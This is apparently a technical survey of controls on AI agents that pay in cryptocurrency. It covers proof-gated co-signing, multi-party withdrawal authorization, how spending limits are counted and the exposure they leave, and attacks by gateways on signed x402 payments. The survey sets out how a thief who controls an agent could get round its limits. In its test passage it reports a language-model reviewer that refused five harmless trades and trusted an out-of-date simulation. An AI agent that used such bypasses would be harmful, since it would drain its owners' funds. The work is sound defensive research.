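The guard's prices may be slightly wrong, so it checks the loss rule for every price within 0.5% of its reference price. It uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for prices in that range at which the transaction would break the rule. If the solver proves that there are none, the transaction passes. In the $9,850 example, the worst case is that the USDC is worth 0.5% more and the ether 0.5% less. The loss is then $249 and the limit about $326, so the trade still passes.

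So far, the guard has checked only the simulation, and the real execution may differ. The guard therefore writes conditions for the real execution. The wallet must not send more than it did in the simulation, and it must receive at least 99% of what it received there. Approved payees must receive their full payments, withdrawal permissions must not exceed their simulated values, and ownership must not change. The solver must then prove that every outcome within the balance limits would satisfy the loss rule.

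In the example, the proof fails at first because the worst-case loss would be $347, which is over the limit, if the wallet received 1% less ether than in the simulation. The guard then removes the 1% tolerance and tries again. The second proof succeeds, so the wallet will accept the trade only if it brings in at least as much ether as it did in the simulation.

The wallet executes the trade and checks the conditions in a single transaction, so nobody can change anything in between. If a condition fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction. Ghosh proves that every completed transaction satisfies the loss rule for every price in the band, however the chain changed after the simulation. Ghosh acknowledges that for a rule this simple, the guard could check the extreme cases without a solver. A solver is more useful when the rules link several assets, and it gives the agent a concrete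 example of what would go wrong.

### What the tests found

Ghosh tested PGS on 260 scripted scenarios with a wallet holding about $1.85 million. In 140 of them, an unprotected wallet would suffer theft or similar harm, and the other 120 were legitimate. Ghosh measured harm mainly by how much money reached the attacker, not by whether a transaction broke PGS's rules.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
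|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist of contracts, functions and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| PGS's rules on the simulation only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| PGS without checks on what payees receive | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full PGS | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Drift, where the attacker changes something after the check, accounts for most of the gap between the simulation-only version and full PGS. In 50 such scenarios, the simulation-only version missed all 50 attacks and the allowlist missed 40, but the attacker gained nothing under full PGS. In 40 cases, the wallet's conditions cancelled the transaction. In the other ten, the attacker read the conditions in advance and looked for a sandwich attack that would satisfy them, but found no profitable one. The result in those ten cases depends on the size of the pools and the 1% tolerance.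 In general, such an attacker could take roughly 1% of what the wallet should receive.

The check on what payees receive mattered in ten scenarios where a token's owner raised its transfer fee to between 30% and 90% after the simulation. The wallet sent the intended amount, so its balance looked right, but the payee received only part of the money. Ghosh's first draft missed a related problem because it counted the amount sent as the payment. An independent audit found the error.

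Ghosh also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, approve or refuse transactions in 120 of the scenarios. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks, while PGS prevented 93.3% of the same attacks. The model detected some risks that PGS does not check for. It refused all five trades that a zero minimum left open to a sandwich attack, but it also refused five harmless trades because their minimum was zero. It approved all five deposits into a fake bridge, a service that claims to move money to another blockchain, because they looked the same as legitimate deposits.

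When shown a simulation, the model caught all five fake pools, up from one, and approved more legitimate transactions. But it caught none of the five attacks in which the attacker replaced a pool's program after the check, down from three. The model apparently relied on the clean simulation, even though the state it described no longer existed when the trade executed. A co-signer that shows simulations to a reviewer, human or machine, should make clear that they describe an earlier state.

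### What Proof-Gated Signing leaves open

All nine of PGS's failures were slow-drain attacks, in which the agent made 20 to 30 trades with a pool that took about 1.8% each time, within the 3% limit. The session budget limited the amount taken to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without protection. An attacker who can start a new session gets a new budget.

The budget also blocks some legitimate trades, because ordinary fees and price movements count as losses. In five sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each, PGS approved 183 of 200, and the budget caused nine of the 17 refusals. When the pools' prices drifted from the guard's reference prices, PGS approved only 155.

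Ghosh designed both the system and the test, so the 93.6% is not an estimate of how well PGS would work against real attackers. Ghosh also simplified the pools and did not measure how often real transactions drift. The proof assumes that the price range is correct, the tokens report balances correctly, and the agent cannot bypass the guard. Unless the owner adds a rule for a real bridge, PGS refuses it as it would a fake one.

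For the research firm, the most important gap is that PGS does not cover signatures made off the blockchain. The co-signer therefore has to check x402 payments separately, since they use such signatures. The on-chain checks would also be expensive for such small purchases. They add about 41,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, which costs about ten cents at a low fee. That is nearly twenty times the median x402 payment, though other networks can be much cheaper.

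### Tying release to the customer's confirmation

PGS enforces the owner's general rules, but it cannot verify that the owner asked for a particular payment. Cui and colleagues address this problem for Bitcoin exchanges with Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization (RBWA). RBWA builds on the Intent-Bound Withdrawal Authorization Protocol of Syed and colleagues, in which one trusted service certifies the customer's instruction. An attacker who took over that service could forge instructions.

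RBWA therefore requires evidence from several parties. The customer uses a separate confirmation key to sign the account, wallet, network, destination, amount, maximum fee, expiry date and a unique identifier. The exchange's issuing service signs the same details. An independent ledger verifies the customer's signature, sets aside the money and signs a record that it did so. Finally, a policy signer, whose key the online wallet requires for every payment, checks all this evidence and decodes the transaction.

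In a test where an attacker had stolen the issuing service's key, a version that trusted this service alone approved a forged payment of 70,000 satoshis, or 0.0007 bitcoin. The version that also required proof from the customer and the ledger approved none.

RBWA also handles the case where an operator pauses withdrawals after a signer has read that they are open but before the signer signs. It records pauses and signing permits in one ordered log. If the pause enters the log first, the signer cannot get a new permit. In 48 tests that deliberately raced a pause against a permit, the permit came first 26 times and the pause 22 times. A comparison version that relied on an earlier reading of the log produced a valid signature after a pause. Even in RBWA, a pause cannot cancel a permit already in the log, because the signature may have left the exchange.

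These protections depend on the customer's key, the screen on which the customer confirms the payment, and the process that registered the key. The ledger and the policy signer must be honest, and the computers that keep the log may crash but must not falsify it. RBWA cannot protect a customer who confirms a thief's address. An attacker with both of the online wallet's keys can ignore the log and empty that wallet. Cui and colleagues ran the prototype on one computer with test money and simulated customers, so they have not tested how reliably people would notice a wrong address.

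If the research firm adopted this design, it would have to keep the confirmation key away from the agent. Otherwise, a thief who controlled the agent could use the key to confirm their own payments. The firm's staff could use the key for rare decisions, such as adding a payee to the list or moving the $5,000 to a new account, and let the co-signer check everyday purchases against the list.

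## How spending limits are counted and what loss they allow

Even a careful co-signer will approve some payments that the research firm would not want. For example, a thief who controls the agent can buy useless data from an approved seller all day. The $100 daily limit is meant to cap the loss, but the firm could lose much more than $100 before it stops the agent, depending on how the limit is counted.

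### Kinds of limit

A per-payment limit stops a single bad purchase, such as a $500 charge for a one-cent page, but does not cap total spending. An agent that may spend up to $1 at a time and pays every five seconds could empty the $5,000 account in about seven hours. Fireblocks, a company that stores keys and signs transactions for institutions, recommends also limiting the running total, because users could otherwise split a large transfer into small ones.

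A limit per period, such as $100 a day, caps the rate of spending. The limit resets each period, so the loss keeps growing until somebody stops the agent.

A limit per payee works only with a fixed list of payees, because a thief can create new blockchain addresses for free. With ten approved sellers and a limit of $20 a day for each, the agent could still spend $200 a day.

A total limit never resets. If the firm allows $1,000 for a whole project, it cannot lose more than that, however slowly it reacts. But an honest agent also has to stop at $1,000 until somebody grants it a new budget.

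The funded balance caps the loss even if every counter fails. Fireblocks advises customers to give each agent a separate account with a small balance. The firm could keep $300 in such an account and the other $4,700 where the agent's key cannot spend it.

### Who keeps the count

| Who counts | Payments included in the count | What defeats the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own code | Those its software makes | Control of the agent |
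| Gateway | Those sent through this gateway | A dishonest gateway, or a second gateway |
| Co-signer | Those it signs | A dishonest co-signer, or a qualified set without the co-signer |
| Smart account | Those its program executes on one blockchain | A key that can replace the program |

A counter in the agent's own code can stop the agent if it gets stuck in a loop, but a thief who controls the agent can bypass the counter. Fireblocks tells customers that its software for x402 payments contains no spending limit. The software can check whether the account holds enough money, but if there is enough, it will pay whatever the merchant charges unless a rule on Fireblocks's side blocks the payment.

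A spending limit does not bind an untrusted gateway if only that gateway counts the spending. Suppose a facilitator promises to submit no more than $100 a day and holds signed payments worth $300. The token contract will accept all of them, so the firm relies entirely on the facilitator's promise to keep each day's spending within the limit.

A co-signer with a veto can count every payment. If it runs several signing machines, they must share one total. Otherwise, under a $100 limit, each machine could approve $100.

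A smart account's program doesn't depend on any company's honesty, and it always has the current total because the blockchain executes transactions in a single order. But the program can count only the payments it executes. In an ordinary x402 payment, the token contract moves the money, so the account's program can't update its total.

### Session keys and delegated permissions

A firm that wants its smart account to enforce the limit can give the agent a session key. Alqithami describes this as a narrow credential that the account recognizes and that usually expires. The owner can revoke it without moving the money to a new address.

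Ethereum's *ERC-7710* standardizes a similar arrangement, called a delegation:

1. The firm authorizes the agent's address to act for its account, within certain conditions.
2. The agent sends the delegation and the payment it wants to make to a contract called the delegation manager.
3. The manager checks both and then calls the firm's account, which makes the payment. If a check fails, the payment does not happen.

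ERC-7710 leaves the conditions to whoever builds the manager. The wallet company MetaMask offers a condition that caps token transfers per period. The allowance resets at the start of each period, and any unused amount does not carry over.

Ethereum's *ERC-7715* covers an earlier step, in which an application asks a wallet for a permission. Each request specifies one blockchain and can include an expiry date. The wallet may grant different terms than the application requested. The standard does not specify how the wallet enforces the granted terms, so the owner has to trust the wallet's software.

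You et al. analyse what such a delegation permits. Their checker starts with everything the agent could do with the account and removes what each condition rules out. To stay within a mandate, the delegation needs a cap, a fixed payee and an end date. A cap of p per period allows total spending of up to p·n over the n periods that the delegation overlaps, so without an end date the total has no limit.

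Whether a condition fixes the payee also depends on which instructions the agent may use. The usual condition fixes the first value in the agent's instruction to the token contract. That value is the payee if the agent may only use "transfer", but if it may also use "approve", the agent can give the same address the right to withdraw tokens and send them anywhere.

x402 accepts ERC-7710 delegations as one way to pay, so an owner can combine it with a counter on the blockchain. Not every provider supports this. Fireblocks' *x402 Agent*, for example, cannot use delegations because Fireblocks cannot sign them.

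### Recording a charge before signing

Let B be the budget for a period, U the amount already committed, and x the most that a new payment could cost. The co-signer should approve the payment only if

U + x ≤ B,

and then add x to U. The committed amount has to include payments that the co-signer has approved but that have not settled yet.

Suppose the agent has spent $60 today and sends two $40 requests at the same moment. Two of the co-signer's processes both read the total as $60. Each adds $40, gets $100, which is within the limit, and signs. The agent has now spent $140. A thief could spend far more by sending fifty such requests at once.

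*APEX* (2026) describes a payment system for agents that buy access to web services, in which the daily total is computed from settled or consumed payments. This total omits requests still in progress, so it is safe only if something else prevents requests from overlapping.

The remedy is to check the limit and update the total in a single step that no other request can interrupt, which databases support as a standard feature. The update must also come before the signature, because if the co-signer's machine signs first and then crashes, it has approved a valid payment without counting it. If the machine instead crashes after recording a charge but before signing, the agent loses $40 of its allowance for the day.

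Some payments do not have a fixed price. In x402's "upto" scheme, the agent signs a maximum and the facilitator decides the final amount at settlement. The co-signer has to count the maximum against the spending limit, because the facilitator may take all of it.

A smart account checks the limit when it executes a payment, so it does not need to reserve money in this way. If two payments would each use the last $40, the later one fails. A merchant that has already delivered may then go unpaid.

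### When a failed payment can free its budget

If a $40 payment fails, it seems fair to restore $40 to the agent's allowance, but it is hard to be sure that the payment has failed.

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel company whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. The company's payment service sends it to the provider but gets no reply, so the company pauses the agent. The payment may still be waiting at the provider and go through minutes later, or it may have already gone through, with only the reply lost. A timeout, a paused agent or a cancellation request therefore does not prove that the money is safe.

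A dishonest gateway could exploit a co-signer that restores an agent's spending allowance based only on the gateway's report that a payment failed. For example, the co-signer signs a $100 payment for the agent, and the gateway falsely reports that it failed. The co-signer restores the allowance and signs another $100 payment, which the gateway also reports as failed. After ten rounds, the gateway has ten valid payments worth $1,000, while the co-signer's total shows no spending.

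The safest rule is never to return a recorded amount to the budget. In a design from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a trusted component records an entry with a payee and a maximum amount before it sends any request to a payment provider. It never removes or lowers an entry, and the sum of the maximum amounts, including fees, must stay within the budget. A retry uses the same identifier, so it doesn't count twice. The design also requires the provider to keep the total charged under each entry, including retries, within that entry's maximum.

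Nandi and colleagues tested how retries were handled, using scripted clients and a simulated payment provider. Across eight cases, one client made one request per case and another made 20 requests in total. Each client's requests led to exactly eight instructions to the provider and four payments.

Other systems refund part of the charge. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a program that reserves an upper bound on the charge before each call to a language model. The program returns the unused part after a successful call but nothing after a failed one. The refund depends on the model provider reporting the true charge, and the paper cites cases of incomplete usage reports.

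The co-signer can safely refund a payment to the agent's allowance when the payment can no longer happen. An x402 payment made with USDC's own transfer function has an expiry time that the token contract enforces. Once the blockchain's clock has passed that time and its final record shows that nobody used the payment's nonce, the co-signer can restore the allowance. A plain signed blockchain transfer has no such expiry, and an expiry time in the agent's request doesn't help if the blockchain never checks it. As You and colleagues note, anyone who holds the signed transfer can submit it until the account uses the transfer's transaction number for something else.

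### The Intent-Bound Withdrawal Authorization Protocol

The Intent-Bound Withdrawal Authorization Protocol (IWAP) of Syed and colleagues combines this way of counting with the co-signer's other checks. They designed it for cryptocurrency exchanges in response to the Binance theft, but the counting rule works equally well for an agent.

In IWAP, the customer confirms a payment to an independent service, which signs the instruction and sends it directly to the signers. The exchange's ordinary servers then propose a transaction. A checker compares the transaction with the instruction and asks a separate service to reserve the money. In one step, that service marks the instruction as used, records which transaction it belongs to and adds the charge to every applicable limit. The signers release a signature only after verifying the reservation.

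The protocol relies on five assumptions:

- The instruction service is honest about what the customer confirmed and about the balance it reserved.
- Every qualified set includes an honest party that enforces the rules.
- The reservation service handles requests in a definite order and never loses a record.
- The software that decodes transactions finds all their effects.
- Separate controls protect changes to the rules, the budgets and the list of signers, as well as recovery and refills.

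Under these assumptions, Syed and colleagues argue for three propositions.

Under intent preservation, a thief who controls the exchange's ordinary servers cannot obtain a signature for anything outside the customer's instruction, because the honest party in the qualified set would see the difference and refuse to sign.

**Single use.** Each instruction can lead to at most one transaction. If several requests use the same instruction, the reservation service handles one first and marks the instruction as used.

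Within one budget period, the running total U never exceeds the budget B. U starts below B, the service adds a charge only when the new total would stay within B, and no later event lowers the total. This does not depend on the instruction service being honest, so the limit should hold even when the instructions are false.

The last proposition covers a single period. Syed and colleagues point out that a budget that renews every hour lets losses build up from hour to hour. They also require each new period to account for payments from the previous one that may still go through.

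### What the IWAP tests found

Syed and colleagues wrote a Python program that implements the main checks and keeps the totals in a local database. To test the counter, they set a budget of 100 units and sent 64 requests at the same time, each for 19 units plus a maximum fee of one unit. In each of 20 trials, the program approved exactly five requests and reserved exactly 100 units. A counter that let all 64 requests read the total before any of them updated it would have committed 1,280 units.

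In another test, the attacker had the instruction service's key and could forge instructions. The attacker submitted 100 payments of nine units, each with a maximum fee of one unit. The forged payments passed the comparison with the instructions, as one would expect, but the limits held:

| Budget | Amount reserved | Amount paid to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 250 | 250 | 225 |
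| 500 | 500 | 450 |

The program also accepted all 3,000 valid requests and rejected all 1,200 rule-breaking ones, which were of twelve kinds. The researchers removed seven of the checks one at a time, and each removal let an attack designed for the missing check succeed. The median decision took 0.234 milliseconds, not counting signing or communication between machines.

These results come from a local reference model with synthetic records. No money moved, the network names were only labels, and the program did not decode real transactions or produce threshold signatures. The researchers did not test what happens when the reservation service runs on several machines that lose contact with each other, which is a likely way for a real shared counter to fail. The tests are better evidence for the counting rule than for any particular deployment of it.

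### How much a thief can take

Exposure is the most money the firm can lose before it stops further payments. It depends on the limit L, the period length w, and the response time D. D runs from when the thief gains control until nobody can get another payment approved, so it includes the time before anyone notices.

Some counters cover a fixed period and reset at a set time, such as midnight. Others cover a rolling period, such as the last 24 hours.

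Suppose the response time touches n fixed periods. It must contain all of the n − 2 periods in the middle and a little of the first and last ones, so D is greater than (n − 2)w. It follows that n is at most ⌈D/w⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The thief can spend L in each period, so

exposure with fixed periods ≤ L(⌈D/w⌉ + 1).

For a rolling period, divide the response time into ⌈D/w⌉ equal parts. If D is not a whole multiple of w, each part is shorter than w, so the thief can spend at most L in it. Therefore

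exposure with a rolling period ≤ L⌈D/w⌉.

If D is an exact multiple of w, the thief may be able to spend one more L. For example, over exactly two days, the thief could spend $100 at the start, $100 after 24 hours and $100 just as the two days end.

Suppose a thief takes over the research firm's agent at 9 p.m. on Friday, and the firm stops it at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the limit resets at midnight, the thief can spend $100 on each of Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday, or $400 in total. With a rolling limit, the thief can spend $100 at 9 p.m. on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, or $300 in total.

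Fixed periods limit how much a faster response helps, because a thief who strikes just before midnight can spend two days' limits, or $200, in two minutes. Shorter periods reduce this problem. A limit of $4.17 an hour allows about the same daily spending but caps the loss over the 60 hours at about $254. It would also block the agent from buying a $40 dataset, so the firm has to weigh the smaller loss against the purchases it wants the agent to make.

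Adding a longer period can help too, but only if that period is also rolling:

| Limits | Exposure over 2.5 days, fixed periods | Exposure over 2.5 days, rolling periods |
|---|---|---|
| $100 a day | $400 | $300 |
| $100 a day and $200 a week | $400 | $200 |
| $100 a day on each of three networks | $1,200 | $900 |

The weekly limit makes no difference in the fixed case if the week begins on Sunday. The thief takes $200 on Friday and Saturday, and then $200 on Sunday and Monday from the new week's budget.

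All these figures assume that the account contains enough money. If its balance is $250 and nobody refills it, the loss cannot exceed $250.

### Separate counters multiply the limit

The firm's exposure triples if its agent can pay on three networks and the full limit applies separately to each. This can easily happen by accident because an ERC-7715 permission applies to one blockchain. An owner who wants the agent to work on three may grant $100 a day on each, which allows $300 a day in total.

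Syed and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. All networks can share one counter, but then every payment has to wait for it. Alternatively, the owner can split the budget between the networks. A split of $40, $30 and $30 keeps the total at $100, but the agent may run out on one network while it has money left on another. Any allowance moved between networks must be deducted from the old network before the agent can spend it on the new one.

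Several agents can together exceed a spending limit that is counted separately for each. Fireblocks' *Policy rule parameters* gives the example of three users with a limit of $1 million every four hours. If the rule counts "per initiator", the three can move $3 million in total. If it counts "accumulated initiators", they can move $1 million in total. Owners can also choose whether to count source accounts and destinations separately or together.

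*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that create other agents. Under its Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, each payment by a sub-agent also counts against its parent's budget, so an agent can't get a larger budget by creating sub-agents. However, AESP keeps a separate limit for each asset and does not convert between them. If an owner allows $100 of USDC and 0.04 ether a day, a thief can spend both amounts each day.

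### When several policies apply

AESP checks eight things before a payment is signed: the amount, the time of day, the payee, the blockchain, the type of operation, whether this would be the agent's first payment, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. It checks the budgets and reserves the amount in one step. Once a signed payment has left the signer, AESP does not release the reservation.

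An owner can give an agent several policies, and a payment needs to pass all eight checks in only one of them. Wang chose this rule so that each policy could grant a specific permission, such as paying a certain seller up to $100. As a result, the most permissive matching policy determines whether a payment is allowed.

Suppose the research firm's everyday policy limits spending to $100 a day. During an outage, the firm adds an emergency policy that allows $1,000 a day to any payee, and forgets to remove it. The emergency policy also approves ordinary purchases, so the $100 limit no longer restricts anything. A thief with 2.5 days could take $3,000 instead of $300. An expiry date on the emergency policy would have prevented this.

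If no policy permits a payment, AESP sends it to a person to decide. Wang warns that an attacker could send so many requests that the person starts approving them without looking. The design also assumes that the agent can reach the signing software only through these checks, because an agent with direct access could ignore every policy.

Other providers handle overlapping rules differently. Circle applies the stricter value when a general limit and a limit for one blockchain both apply. Fireblocks reads its rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches, so a broad permission near the top can prevent a stricter rule below it from being applied. An owner who moves the same rules from one provider to another may therefore end up with a different limit.

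### Refills, prices and fees

Automatic refills weaken the cap that a small balance puts on losses. Suppose the firm keeps $150 in the agent's account, sets no daily limit and tops the account up to $150 every midnight. Between Friday evening and Monday morning there are three refills, so the thief can take $600. If the firm instead refills the account whenever the balance runs low, the thief can drain the account that supplies the money. Syed and colleagues therefore require independent approval for refills, and Fireblocks recommends combining scheduled refills with a limit per period.

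If the agent can spend assets other than dollar stablecoins, the dollar loss a limit allows can depend on their prices. A limit of 0.04 ether allows a loss of $100 when ether costs $2,500 and $120 when it costs $3,000. A limit in dollars can also allow a larger loss than intended if the counter uses an out-of-date price. If it still values ether at $2,500 when the market price is $3,000, a thief gets $120 of ether for every $100 counted. Using the high end of the likely price range would be more cautious. Fireblocks takes its dollar and euro values from the price service CoinMarketCap.

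Fees can exceed the price of a purchase. In x402, the facilitator pays the blockchain's fee, so the firm needs to count only the price. If the firm's own account paid a ten-cent fee on each half-cent purchase, 1,000 purchases would cost $105, but a budget that ignored fees would count only $5. IWAP avoids this undercount by reserving the maximum fee along with the payment, which is why the attacker in its test received only 90 of the 100 units.

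### What Circle and Fireblocks count

Circle offers wallets for AI agents with limits on transfers and x402 payments. The owner sets caps for a single payment, a day, a week and a month, and none may be larger than the next. According to Circle, the daily, weekly and monthly caps apply over rolling windows. A general limit covers all the Ethereum-compatible networks that Circle supports. If the owner sets no custom limit, the wallet can move up to 100 USDC a month. Circle confirms each change to the limits with a code sent by email.

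The limits cover USDC and Circle's euro stablecoin, EURC. They also cover approvals, which let someone else withdraw tokens later. Circle counts an approval at its full amount when the agent submits it. The later withdrawal doesn't pass through Circle's checks, so a new limit has no effect on approvals the agent granted earlier. The owner has to revoke those separately.

Fordefi, another wallet company, has counted approvals differently. *Rule Conditions and Actions*, part of its older documentation, states that an unlimited approval counts as zero towards the daily limit. Under that rule, a thief could obtain the right to withdraw every token in the account without using any of the limit. The owner would need a separate rule to block unlimited approvals.

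Fireblocks can add up transfers over periods of up to 15 days. For agents that use x402, it recommends a cap of $1 or less per payment and an hourly or daily cap that matches the agent's budget. But its agent software pays by signing typed messages, which are structured data that the wallet signs without submitting a transaction. In its general policy guide, Fireblocks lists neither an amount nor a time limit among the settings for typed messages, and it offers time limits for transfers but not for contract calls. A newer feature in early access adds amount ranges to typed-message rules, and Fireblocks lists ready-made settings for three trading platforms but not for x402.

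The gap in the settings does not prove that the caps fail, because Fireblocks may count x402 payments in some other way. The research firm could test this by setting an hourly cap of two cents, having the agent buy three one-cent pages, and checking whether Fireblocks refuses to sign the third payment.

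## What a gateway can do with a signed payment

Once the research firm's agent and co-signer have signed and sent a $40 payment, they have little control over it. The merchant's server, the facilitator and any other service that handles the request can keep a copy. What they can do with that copy depends on which details the signature covers and which of those details the token contract checks.

### From redirecting a payment to dropping it

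| What a dishonest gateway might try | What prevents it | In an ordinary x402 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the money | Signed payee address | Prevented |
| Take more than the price | Signed amount | Prevented |
| Draw the money again | Nonce that the token contract accepts only once | Prevented |
| Use the payment on another blockchain | Signed chain identifier | Prevented |
| Delay the payment | Signed expiry time | Possible until it expires |
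| Submit it before the intended facilitator | Signed rule about who may submit | Possible |
| Present it as payment for another order | Order details covered by the signature | Possible if the merchant does not keep track |
| Drop it | Nothing | Possible |

A dishonest gateway therefore cannot steal the $40 or collect it twice, but it can still cause losses by choosing when to submit the payment and what to tell the merchant.

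A delay can make the firm pay twice. Suppose the gateway neither submits the payment nor answers. The agent assumes that the payment failed, signs a new one for $40 and sends it through a different gateway. The first gateway then submits the old payment, and the firm has paid $80 for one dataset. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* tested 30 such pairs. All of them passed both a check of their fields and expiry dates and a check against a list of approved addresses, because each payment was correct by itself. If the agent reuses the first payment's nonce for the retry, the token contract will accept only one of the two. The firm can also wait for the first payment to expire before retrying, or it can cancel that payment on the blockchain, though the gateway may submit it before the cancellation arrives.

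A payment can also go wrong if an outsider submits it before the merchant's facilitator does. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) demonstrated this in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* against a live service on Base's test network. The merchant received the money, but the facilitator's attempt failed because the nonce was already used. The server therefore treated the request as unpaid and returned another 402. The outsider gained nothing directly, but the buyer paid without getting the goods.

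The signature also does not identify the order. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, signed a payment for one item and presented it for another at the same price. Their test merchant accepted it in all 100 rounds. A gateway could use the firm's $40 payment to get a different $40 dataset for itself, and the merchant might then treat the firm's own order as unpaid. In a public registry of 24,875 items for sale over x402, Ling and colleagues found that 38% of the hosts sold several items at the same price. A merchant can protect itself by recording which nonce it received for which order, but this does not help if the gateway reaches the merchant before the agent.

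Some authorizations for payments without a fixed price can be charged more than once. Ling and colleagues describe a version of x402's "upto" scheme that works like an allowance, with no separate nonce for each charge. If the owner allows $1 and each call costs one cent, anyone who captures the authorization can make up to 99 more calls at the owner's expense. x402's Permit2 contract for such payments avoids this problem because, according to You and colleagues, it accepts each signature only once.

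### The authority gap

In *Signed but Unbound*, You and colleagues give the authority gap a precise definition. They call a sequence of blockchain transactions a history. Let A be the set of histories that the mandate allows, and let P be the set of histories that an adversary could cause with the signed payment. The authority gap is everything in P that is not in A:

gap = P \ A.

A history is in A if the payment never moves money, or if it settles in a single transaction that moves exactly the agreed amount from the payer to the merchant. That transaction must come from the agreed submitter, on the right blockchain, within the agreed period and before any cancellation. The merchant's check must also accept it for the agreed order and no other. If the gap is empty, the signature is called "mandate-exact".

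They compare different kinds of authorization by looking for nine classes of violation:

- Payee: money reaches someone other than the merchant.
- Overdraw: one transfer exceeds the agreed amount.
- Total: the transfers together exceed the agreed amount.
- Late: a transfer happens after the deadline.
- Redeemer: someone other than the agreed submitter causes the transfer.
- Order: the merchant accepts the payment for another order at the same price.
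- Chain: the transfer happens on another blockchain.
- Residual: further transfers are still possible after the agreed one.
- Revoke: a transfer happens after the payer has cancelled.

An authorization can avoid all nine and still permit payments that the mandate does not. For example, a mandate for one payment of ten tokens does not permit two payments of five, but an allowance of ten tokens does, because neither the individual transfers nor their total exceeds the limit.

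### The 31,800 trials

You et al. examined 12 kinds of authorization. They first worked out from the specifications which violations each kind rules out. Then they copied from Base the code of USDC, Permit2 and Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol to a local test environment and attempted every violation. For each kind they generated 300 mandates, with amounts of up to 1,000 USDC and periods from 30 seconds to one day.

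Twelve kinds and nine classes make 108 combinations. The researchers did not run two of them, because the format of blockchain transactions already rules those violations out. The other 106, with 300 mandates each, gave 31,800 trials, and every trial matched the prediction. This table shows nine of the 12 kinds:

| Kind of authorization | Violations it leaves open | Who can submit it | Does the signing request name the merchant? |
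|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited token approval | Payee, overdraw, total, late, order, residual | Named spender | No |
| ERC-2612 permit (a signed allowance) | Payee, late, order | Named spender | No |
| Plain Permit2 transfer | Payee, order | Named spender | No |
| Ordinary x402 payment | Redeemer, order | Anyone | Yes |
| The same, with the order in the nonce | Redeemer | Anyone | Yes |
| Payee-only payment, with the order in the nonce | None | Merchant | Yes |
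| Permit2 with facilitator and order in the signature | None, but needs a standing allowance | Named facilitator | Yes |
| Commerce Payments Protocol | None | Named facilitator | No |
| MandateLock | None | Named facilitator | No |

For each combination, all 300 trials ended the same way, so You et al. treat the experiment as 106 checks of how the code behaves. They wrote the predictions, the attacks and the scoring themselves. A failed attack does not prove that other attacks would fail, so the stronger claims depend on their derivation from the contracts' rules.

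The trials show that the order problem arises because x402 software picks a random nonce, which the merchant cannot connect to an order. When the nonce was instead a hash of the mandate's terms, successful order substitutions fell from 300 out of 300 to none. The merchant can compute the same hash from its own quote and compare it with the nonce. The token contract does not need to change, because it only checks that the nonce is unused. A forum post, *Using the ERC 3009 permit nonce for intent witness data*, proposes a similar technique for trading, in which an exchange's contract recomputes the nonce to confirm the terms of the payer's order.

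Restricting who can submit a payment is harder. The token standard ERC-3009 includes a second function that only the payee can call, which prevents outsiders from submitting first. But a merchant with an ordinary account would then have to submit each payment itself and pay the transaction fee, and x402 exists partly to let a facilitator do this.

### How many payments are open to any holder

*Signed but Unbound* (You et al.) examines a sample of 26,653 USDC payments on Base, drawn from 60 short windows. For 98.7% of them, anyone who held the payment's signature could have submitted it. The Commerce Payments Protocol accounted for 0.5%, and the researchers could not classify 0.7%. None of the payments they attributed to x402 used the payee-only function.

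The median payment was valid for another 296 seconds when it was submitted, so the gateway could have waited almost five minutes longer. About 0.6% of the payments had more than 30 days left, which would let a gateway leave the payer unsure for a month whether the money would be taken. A co-signer can prevent this by refusing to sign payments that stay valid for longer than a few minutes.

In 20-second slices of the data, 40.1% of payments had a validity period that overlapped with that of another payment with the same payer, payee and amount. A merchant that checks only the payee and amount cannot tell such payments apart.

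These figures measure opportunities for misuse, and evidence of actual misuse is harder to find. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 2% of x402 transactions on Base failed in late 2025, and that in 56% of those failures the payment had already been used or cancelled. Outsiders submitting payments first would produce this pattern, but so would facilitators retrying their own submissions.

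### How MandateLock works

MandateLock is a small contract that You and colleagues wrote to close the authority gap without changing USDC. It receives the payment and forwards it to the merchant in the same transaction. Suppose the research firm buys the $40 dataset this way:

1. The merchant's quote names the lock contract, the merchant's own address, the price, the period, the facilitator and the order.
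2. A trusted signer shows these terms to the owner for approval. It also checks that the approved blockchain matches the wallet's current network, the lock's location and the network in the signing request.
3. The signer computes the nonce as a hash of all the terms, including the blockchain and the lock's address.
4. It signs a payee-only payment of $40 to the lock. Nobody except the lock can submit this to the token contract.
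5. The facilitator sends the terms and the signature to the lock.
6. The lock checks that the token is correct, that the sender is the named facilitator and that the period has not ended. It then recomputes the nonce from the terms it received.
7. The lock asks the token contract for the money. If the facilitator has changed any term, the recomputed nonce differs from the signed one and the token contract refuses.
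8. The lock confirms that exactly $40 arrived, forwards it to the merchant and records the nonce and order number.
9. The merchant recomputes the nonce from its own quote and accepts the payment only if the two match.

If any step from 6 to 8 fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, so the money cannot get stuck in the lock.

You and colleagues prove that the signature is mandate-exact under four assumptions:

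- The token contract behaves as specified.
- The payer has an ordinary account without a program, and nobody can forge its signatures.
- Nobody can find two sets of terms with the same hash.
- The signer signs only terms that the owner has approved, after checking the network.

The proof considers how an adversary could get the token contract to accept a payment through the lock that breaks the approved terms. The lock always builds its request from the terms it received. If the payer never signed that request, the adversary must have forged a signature. If the payer did sign it but for different terms, then both sets of terms must have the same hash. Therefore

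chance of a violation ≤ chance of a forgery + chance of finding a hash collision,

and both chances are negligible for the methods in use today.

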